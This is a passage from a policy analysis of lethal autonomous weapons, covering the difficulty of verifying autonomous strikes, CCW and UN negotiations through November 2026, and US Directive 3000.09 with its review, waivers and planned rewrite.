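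Radio monitoring helps less than Theatrum Belli's objection suggests. A drone that is silent in its last minute might have selected its own target, or an operator might have marked the target before a jammer cut the link. A working video link does not prove that a human selected the target either, since the operator may only be watching. Bombing from a crewed aircraft is even harder to interpret, because the pilot releases the bomb in every case and the software finished its part hours earlier in an office.

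The best evidence would be the attacker's own records, showing when an officer opened a target's file, what the screen displayed and when the officer approved the strike. A drone that has cut its link may leave no such record, as Small Wars Journal points out. Where records exist, the attacker controls them and would still have to prove to a rival that they are genuine.

The small number of confirmed autonomous attacks is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Armed forces could be carrying out many that outsiders have not recognised as autonomous. A drone maker can also claim one to attract customers, with little risk that anyone will disprove it.

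### Has practice overtaken a ban?

Some analysts conclude that it is too late for a ban. Nasu argues that states keep a weapons treaty only when the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its benefits to them, and expects any ban driven by fear of an unfamiliar technology to fail. Gerald Mako, who wrote Small Wars Journal's longer article on the Chasiv Yar test, warns that once autonomous attacks prove effective, rivals will feel pressure to copy them. He wants the United States to promote standards for testing and accountability instead of a complete ban, while keeping human judgment in decisions to kill.

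Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* argues that it is time to settle the difficult definitions. The ICRC said in an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová also reprints, that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods and away from civilians. It considered its proposed limits consistent with that practice, so most armies would have had to change little.

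Any ban broad enough to cover target lock would prohibit a technology already in use. Ukraine relies on it heavily, and an army whose radio links fail near the target would be unlikely to give it up. There is much less evidence of machines selecting people to kill. It consists of an ambiguous paragraph about Libya and one developer's account of a test that Ukraine apparently did not repeat. Unless armies are already using such weapons in secret, a rule against them would still come before their widespread use, just as blinding lasers were banned before they were widely used.

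That could change quickly, because a drone that can recognise a lorry well enough to follow it already has much of what it needs to look for one. Ukraine's restriction on autonomous attacks against people may not last either. At the press conference where Kokhanovskyy described the test, officials indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax the restriction.

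## The negotiations between states on autonomous weapons

Only an agreement between states could bind both Ukraine's drone makers and Russia's. Governments have sought one mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. By the end of 2026, they had agreed on a description of these weapons and some general duties for the people who use them, but not on any new prohibition or on whether a future agreement would be binding.

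### From the first meeting to the 2023 mandate

The talks began with informal meetings of experts, which the CCW's members authorised in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 a Review Conference, held every five years for members to decide the convention's next steps, replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group is open to every member and also decides by consensus.

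In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles, none of which bans or defines a weapon. Most restate existing law, including that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review new weapons and protect them against hacking and theft. One principle protects developers by ruling out measures that would hamper peaceful uses of the technology. Another describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework". Russia later cited that principle when it told the United Nations General Assembly that the expert group was "the only and best forum".

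The 2021 Review Conference was supposed to decide the next step but failed to do so. By then, forty countries wanted new law, and most of the countries present were willing to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but few countries supported it. The conference ended by giving the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures, if there was money for the meetings.

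In 2023 the group received a better mandate, under which it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", by the end of 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech published by the Dutch government as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording meant that supporters of a treaty could draft parts of one while opponents could still maintain that the group was not negotiating a treaty.

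### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group met formally for thirty days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The following week In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference, where more than twenty governments commented on it. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is the best public account of what was added to the text and what was removed, although it was generated by speech-recognition software and is not an official record.

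The text begins by defining the weapons it covers by their capacity, after the group rejected proposals to define them by purpose or primary function. One passage deals with how much people must decide in advance for a weapon to fall outside the definition. In den Bosch, the chair, explained in remarks recorded by the United Nations that a weapon is still covered if its users choose only a category of targets and leave it to find them. It is not covered if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. This distinction is very close to the Pentagon's between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it has the same weakness if the formation scatters. The chair's explanation is not part of the text. Colombia and Ireland want it to guide future work, but other members are not obliged to follow it.

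The text then affirms that international humanitarian law applies. Members disagree about whether it also prohibits anything. France and Spain said it follows the two-tier approach, under which some autonomous weapons are banned and the rest regulated. Cuba complained that this approach had disappeared. Brazil complained that the wording on prohibitions was diluted and left out even the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. They probably disagree because, as the ICRC described it, the text is structured as prohibitions and restrictions but contains mostly general rules that already bind every attacker. The two specific bans the ICRC had wanted, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, had broad support but were not in the final version.

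Earlier drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The adopted text requires "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government could try to argue that a computer may exercise control. Greece preferred the old wording but told the United Nations meeting that it could accept the change because the text makes clear elsewhere that people exercise the control. Italy noted that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, which would allow a commander to do so by setting limits before launch.

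Two omissions from the text matter more than its word order. Norway regretted that the text does not require a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Without that rule, a drone sent to find artillery could switch to lorries by itself, as long as its users could show in some other way that they were in control. RBC-Ukraine reported that during about fifteen hours of amendments, American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. That requirement would have ruled out most weapons that search for targets after losing contact with their operators.

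The measures for reducing risk apply at several stages of a weapon's life. People must be able to understand how it will be used and what effects to expect, and states should reduce bias in the system. Earlier drafts also required weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable (investigators could reconstruct what the machine did). Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway regretted losing some or all of these words. A duty to repeat the legal review after modifying a weapon was also dropped, which leaves a large gap for weapons whose behaviour can change with a software update. The United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications.

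The last substantive part concerns responsibility. It repeats that accountability cannot pass to a machine, as the principles of 2019 did.

None of this is binding. Turkey stated that it understands "must" throughout the text to describe duties a state already has. The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government that accepted them all could still reject any of them in a treaty. The ICRC considered it a missed opportunity that the text gives no specific guidance to the people who develop and use the weapons. For example, the text does not say how long a drone may search for targets near a village.

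### The case for a two-tier treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that general duties leave each government to decide what those duties require. Austria told the September meeting that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and that a protocol would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". If one army considers a ten-minute search for targets lawful and its neighbour allows ten hours, both can claim to respect the law, and neither can predict what the other's weapons will do.

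Brazil accepted that the CCW was the best place for an agreement but said that the aim "cannot be indefinitely postponed". The ICRC added that the remaining disagreements were a subject for negotiations and no reason to delay them. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals may find autonomous weapons that target people increasingly easy to obtain unless states prohibit them.

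This case is strongest for autonomous weapons that target people, since armies apparently do not yet rely on them. It is weaker for weapons already in wide use, because states negotiating a treaty would have to settle questions that the experts could not settle in three years.

### The American case for existing law

In September, the United States' delegate said the group should keep "elaborating and clarifying" how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and what states should do to comply. The delegate also asked for more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and "voluntary exchanges among states on their practice". Weapons and the ways armies use them are changing fast, the delegate said, and the group would have to keep up.

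This argument has some force. A rule written in 2014 might have concentrated on large armed drones and missed the small ones that now steer themselves through jamming. Voluntary exchanges could also show governments which precautions work, something none of them can learn from its own forces alone. But the argument could be repeated indefinitely, because the technology will still be changing in 2028. States would also learn from the exchanges only what other governments chose to reveal.

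### Russia and India

Russia goes further and sees no "convincing arguments for the need to introduce any preventive additional restrictions". It says that human control is important but that states should choose its forms themselves, and that autonomous weapons can greatly reduce the harm done in war. The last claim has some merit, since a weapon that hits a tank on the first attempt does less damage than an hour of shelling. But the weapon has to recognise the tank, and Russia has published nothing that would let outsiders judge how well its weapons do this.

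India is often listed as an opponent of a treaty, partly because it voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Its statement in September was more cautious than hostile. India supported the agreed elements, asked for a place where states could compare how they apply those elements, and wanted the group to continue with "sufficient time". It also warned that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" and that members live with "different security realities". These are arguments against moving too quickly and against rules that other states write without India. On this record, India resists a treaty now but has not ruled one out.

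### China's ambiguity

China told the September meeting only that it supported the continued development of rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone. It defines "unacceptable" weapons so narrowly that it can favour a ban that would affect almost nothing an army is likely to buy. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states that wanted new law, but said it wanted a ban "on use only", which would let China develop and stockpile the weapons. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

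Like the ban on blinding lasers, a ban on weapons that nobody can stop once they start might succeed because armies would give up little. It would at least establish that some autonomous weapons are unlawful as such. But China's ban would cover only weapons with all five of its characteristics, so a manufacturer could escape it by adding an off switch.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how states divide when no single state can block the result. Its resolutions are not binding.

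| Vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report on states' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | Completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | Negotiating an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full UN General Assembly held the first three votes, and its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the third. The fourth took place in the Assembly's First Committee, where all members also vote.

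Support for the resolutions has hardly changed since 2024, and few governments have withdrawn it, even though the requests have become more demanding. The main exception is the United States, which voted for the first resolution and against the last two. In October 2026, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

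Voting for negotiations commits a state to less than signing a treaty does. About 100 countries supported binding rules in November 2026, and a smaller number had committed to negotiating on the basis of the experts' text. That number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them, just over half. Most of the states with the largest arsenals are not among the 66.

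### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to Geneva with a proposal to open negotiations on a binding treaty and wanted to finish them within a year. The United States suggested five years, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, and France sought a compromise with both binding and non-binding parts.

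The delegates spent much of the week on matters other than autonomous weapons. On the opening day, 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate. The conference could not adopt its agenda without consensus on this, so members had to talk informally. On Thursday Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

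A year earlier, Australia (2025) had already submitted a protest on behalf of more than forty states against attempts to exclude observers. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the annual meeting that year, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes. In 2026, according to Al Bayan, the conference rejected Russia's request for tight limits on observers' right to speak. Some states outside the convention were still kept out of the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest.

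The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Members gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The procedural quarrel also kept members from reviewing how states were carrying out existing rules on mines and other weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, found this "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

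### Who blocked a stronger mandate

Reports of the conference disagree about who was responsible. Africanews names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of regulation. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, names only the United States and Russia. Diplomats told the Guardian, as relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while American delegates had looked for wording that everyone could accept, though they would not commit to a binding treaty.

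The Guardian's version fits the public record best. Russia publicly objected to the agenda, and the American statement in September suggested that the United States wanted the talks to continue slowly. Israel said in September that the elements did not prejudge the form of any agreement, and it voted against the October resolution, but no report describes it as leading the opposition.

Russia may not have been the only obstacle to a treaty. The United States could also have blocked a binding mandate by itself, and nobody can know whether it would have done so if Russia had given way. The same account lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. This is certainly right about Turkey, which had told the experts that their work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It is too simple a description of France, whose delegate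 said in September that the new mandate could be one for negotiations. China and Iran reportedly expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, only weeks after abstaining in New York. A government risks little by expressing such support when it expects another state to object.

### What "elaborate an instrument" commits states to

The mandate commits members to working on the text of an agreement, which goes beyond the "elements" of 2023. According to Anews, the experts must also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said the work would clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can only be regulated. If it does, states will have to argue about particular weapons, which they could avoid under the September text.

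Members have not promised to finish, to adopt what the experts write or to make it binding, and any one of them can still refuse at each stage. Thoni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and treaty supporters regard the decision to replace it as a serious loss. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

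The wording of a mandate affects the outcome less than either side suggests. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding treaty five years later, though that mandate had specified a convention. In 2002 the CCW's members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded shells and bombs left behind after a war, without specifying that it would be binding. A year later they adopted it as the CCW's fifth protocol, which is binding. So a vague mandate can lead to a treaty if the members want one by the end. The 2021 mandate also used the word "elaborate", but it produced no agreement.

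The CCW adopted a protocol in 2003, so some reports are wrong to claim that it has made no new law for 30 years. Norway cited the 2003 talks as a model in September, because the protocol's negotiators had met alongside specialists who dealt with technical questions. The subject was easier than autonomous weapons, however, because the protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war and did not require anyone to give up a useful weapon.

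If the group keeps its usual ten days a year, it will have twenty days to write the instrument, ten fewer than it needed for the elements. The United States wants more sessions. Before the conference, Panama said that five days would be enough if the new mandate merely repeated the old one.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

Some governments have tried to agree on voluntary standards outside the CCW. In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agree to test military AI throughout its life, train people to recognise its limits and guard against automation bias, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The version that states have endorsed since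 November 2023 omits the first version's promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

The declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support systems that a CCW agreement on autonomous weapons would probably leave out. It also addresses several failures found in the Patriot accidents, such as poor training and inadequate testing. But it prohibits nothing and includes no way to check whether states comply, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

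The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action. A similar number supported a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign, while Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that did.

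The United States had also changed its position in New York. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. These changes weaken the argument that voluntary standards are a realistic substitute for a treaty because the military powers will accept them. Support for the summits fell even though their declarations were not binding, and the United States, which had done most to promote the voluntary route in 2023, declined to sign in 2026.

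### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as the governments behind the ban on anti-personnel mines did. The ban on cluster munitions is the closer precedent. In October 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden submitted a *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006) on those weapons to the CCW, but the CCW's members did not agree. Norway began separate talks in February 2007. Fifteen months later, 107 states took part in the Dublin conference that adopted the treaty, according to the *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs. Four of the six countries behind the 2006 proposal were also among the seven that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026.

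States could start negotiations by two other routes. The General Assembly can open them by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Panama has also pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 members that say they are ready to negotiate would be just enough. But the conference would probably have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as the original convention was adopted, so any member could still veto it.

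Leaving would let negotiators keep the provisions that were dropped in September, including bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. A treaty can also affect states that don't join it. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban. But the United States still sent Ukraine cluster shells from its stocks in 2023.

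Singapore made the best argument against leaving the current forum. Its delegate said that many states would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one "would not be the gold standard that the world requires" if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed outside. South Korea and India warned that separate talks would produce competing sets of rules. Even South Africa, which wants negotiations on a treaty, cautioned against moving them elsewhere. A breakaway group could therefore lose some of the states that vote for a treaty in New York, and it would need their support even more because the states with the largest arsenals would be absent.

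The choice also depends on which rule the supporters want most. A limit on how long a drone may search for targets, or a requirement to record its decisions, does little good if Russia, the United States and China ignore it, because their forces are the ones that might face each other in a crisis. A ban on weapons that target people could do more without those three states, because it would bind the members' own armies and manufacturers and give governments a legal reason to stop sales to armed groups. But members with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty might leave, as happened with the Ottawa convention.

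## National rules on autonomy in weapons

A government can restrict its own forces without a treaty, and the United States has done so more openly than any other military power. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The directive's stated aim, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as the Patriot accidents of 2003.

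The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before the armed forces build and use them. It does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the experiment on identifying aircraft and then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

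### Which weapons need a senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development, and again before fielding (making it available for operations). Two of the three are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

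Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous use;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction on targets;
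- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

| Example | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A drone that can attack only the vehicle its operator marked | No |
| A warship's gun that fires by itself at missiles while a sailor supervises | No |
| A supervised gun that selects and shoots intruders at a base | Yes |
| A drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | Yes |
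| A mine | No, because the directive does not cover mines |

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for a gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile. But it would probably also cover the Patriot's automatic mode, even though a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and their operators must have clear controls and proper training.

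The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to software that only recommends targets. It would therefore not require approval for an AI agent that broke into an enemy's radar network or a system that ranked a thousand targets for officers to approve.

### A drone swarm under review

Suppose the Army wants 40 drones that can search 50 square kilometres for an hour and destroy any enemy artillery they find. It expects jamming to cut their radio links.

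The directive does not apply while the project is laboratory research or an early field experiment. When the Army wants to begin formal development, officials have to classify the swarm. "Any enemy artillery" is a general class of targets, so the drones would choose their own targets and need a senior review. If an operator selected the six guns of one battery, and the drones had no other mode, they would be semi-autonomous and exempt from that review.

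The three officials must then verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment, limits the risk to anything that is not a target, and reduces the chance and consequences of failure. They also need a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic tests and for complying with the Pentagon's AI principles. The drones must complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. A drone that cannot do so must stop or get instructions from an operator, and if its link is jammed, its only option is to stop.

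The hardest judgment concerns mistakes. If each drone flies past five civilian lorries or tractors and mistakes one in 1,000 such vehicles for a gun, the expected number of wrong attacks on each mission is

40 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.2,

or one wrong attack in every five missions. The Department of Defense sets no maximum. It requires "acceptable levels" of risk that still allow the mission to succeed, so the officials could approve or reject this swarm without breaking the rule. As with the self-destructing mines, confirming a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, but here each test would also have to resemble the battlefield.

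Before units field the drones, the officials check the test results, the training and the final legal review. They also confirm that engineers can reprogram the drones quickly to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes in how and where units use them. A commander may then launch the swarm without approving each attack. The commander exercises human judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

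If the Army later wanted the drones to attack lorries as well, it would probably need both approvals again. The directive requires new approvals when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. It does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether a software update that helps the drones recognise the same guns under snow would need them too.

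### Waivers and unpublished reviews

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply after a waiver, but the senior officials no longer have to check the results. The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

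Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to disclose more to its committees through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must report each waiver in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, but it has 30 days to do so, and the weapon could be used before Congress hears of the waiver.

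The public knows much less about how the Pentagon applies the directive. In October 2023 the department would not discuss the reviews held under the new version, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. Just Security found no reports that American forces had deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack, but also no official statement ruling this out. No count of approvals, refusals or waivers appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers stop dangerous designs or approve everything.

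A US Government Accountability Office report published on 14 October 2026 provides some indirect evidence. The agency questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

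The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The guidelines are also separate from the directive, although the directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's wider policy on responsible AI. The survey suggests that the department is short of people who can turn general principles into requirements engineers can test.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

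President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for reliable, controllable systems and commanders who remain accountable. The title of EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) overstates what the memorandum does on weapons, since the memorandum leaves the Pentagon to decide which parts of the directive should change.

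Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, how the department would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also warned that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians or allied troops, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

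The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently published no revised directive by early December. It may have finished one without releasing it, since it approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

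A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, because the official was describing current practice. The statement does not commit the Pentagon to continuing that practice.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

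Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could increase the pressure to approve weapons quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memorandum of 30 November, the Pentagon should propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October. The command's mission is to help the armed forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems.

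Creating the command requires a law, and the planners intended to discuss the command's powers with Congress in December. They wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts that the plan would get enough support in the annual defence bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June, with some authority over testing and limited authority over purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Combining these roles could shorten the time between discovering a fault and correcting it. It could also mean that the organisation responsible for fielding drones quickly would judge whether they were ready. Under the current directive, the senior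 review would remain outside the command, which makes it more important that the rewritten directive preserve that review.

### The Senate committee's draft

The same committee also wants to put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. It approved its version of the 2027 defence bill in June by 18 votes to 9. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions on autonomy, which largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and which the committee's Republican majority accepted. They would require that:

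- people can supervise a weapon, receive enough information to monitor it, and intervene or end its operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- the Pentagon maintains the senior review and tests weapons against realistic enemies;
- a central repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

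The repository would include near misses, which the Patriot's record lacks, so the Pentagon could estimate how often a weapon selects the wrong target and how often its crew notices the error. If the records of target selection survived an attack, they would help establish whether a person or a machine chose the target.

The draft keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Neither phrase requires a person to approve each attack. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would prevent the Pentagon from eliminating people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This protection is limited, because a commander who launches the artillery-hunting swarm also counts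 as a person in the chain. The provision would matter more as a protection against the rewrite, since a directive cannot override a law.

The draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. This would write part of the Lima promise into American law but, like that promise, would not cover AI used for warning or advice. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

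The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress approved both, the office would have few people left to do the required tests.

The House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill in late November, so it is not yet known which provisions will survive. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged Congress to include strong limits.

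### Britain, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Other military powers publish much less, so a fair comparison is difficult. Britain comes closest to the American approach. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government has also said that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The required involvement varies with the circumstances, so the policy is flexible and vague, like the American standard.

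China and Russia are not known to have published any procedure that names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon or the tests it must pass. Both have argued at the CCW for leaving such controls largely to each state. Their armed forces may have strict internal rules, but other governments cannot rely on them without seeing them.

Israel's best-known rule requires analysts to verify each target independently. It concerns decision-support systems, which the American directive does not cover. Ukraine reportedly forbids fully autonomous attacks on people but may relax the ban.

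Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine belong to the protocol, but Israel and the United States do not. American forces carry out legal reviews under their own policy. The protocol does not require states to publish the results, so Russia can have a stronger legal duty than the United States to review its weapons and still reveal less about its reviews.

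### Speed and flexibility, or a law

The administration justifies moving quickly by arguing that rivals will not wait. Trump's memorandum describes competitors using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In a January 2026 strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

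The directive's own rules provide a better argument for flexibility, because a substantial change in the enemy's countermeasures can require two new approvals. If the enemy invents a new decoy every month and the reviews take two months, the swarm's approved software will always be out of date. An outdated weapon may also be more dangerous to civilians, because software that cannot recognise a decoy may make other mistakes.

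The Pentagon has tried to shorten such delays for weapons that shoot down drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a policy under which officials reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions and generally complete legal reviews within ten days. Reusing sound data is sensible, but the policy also requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons for refusing a request. The release mentions no matching duty to justify an approval, so an official who had doubts and faced a deadline would find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

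Supporters of a law reply that a safeguard matters most when leaders are in a hurry, and that leaders in a hurry can change a directive too easily. Hegseth could remove the senior review by signing a new version of the directive. If Congress had written the review into law, removing it would take a vote in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

A law can also become outdated, especially if it sets technical thresholds. The Senate draft mostly avoids this by requiring functions, such as a way to stop the weapon, without specifying how engineers should provide them. A sensible compromise would put the review, the records and the reporting of failures into law, and leave the Pentagon to update the test methods. The waiver is harder to settle, because if Congress codified the existing process, it might codify the waiver too, unless it set a time limit or required someone outside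 the Pentagon to agree.

### What a rule with a waiver is worth to other states

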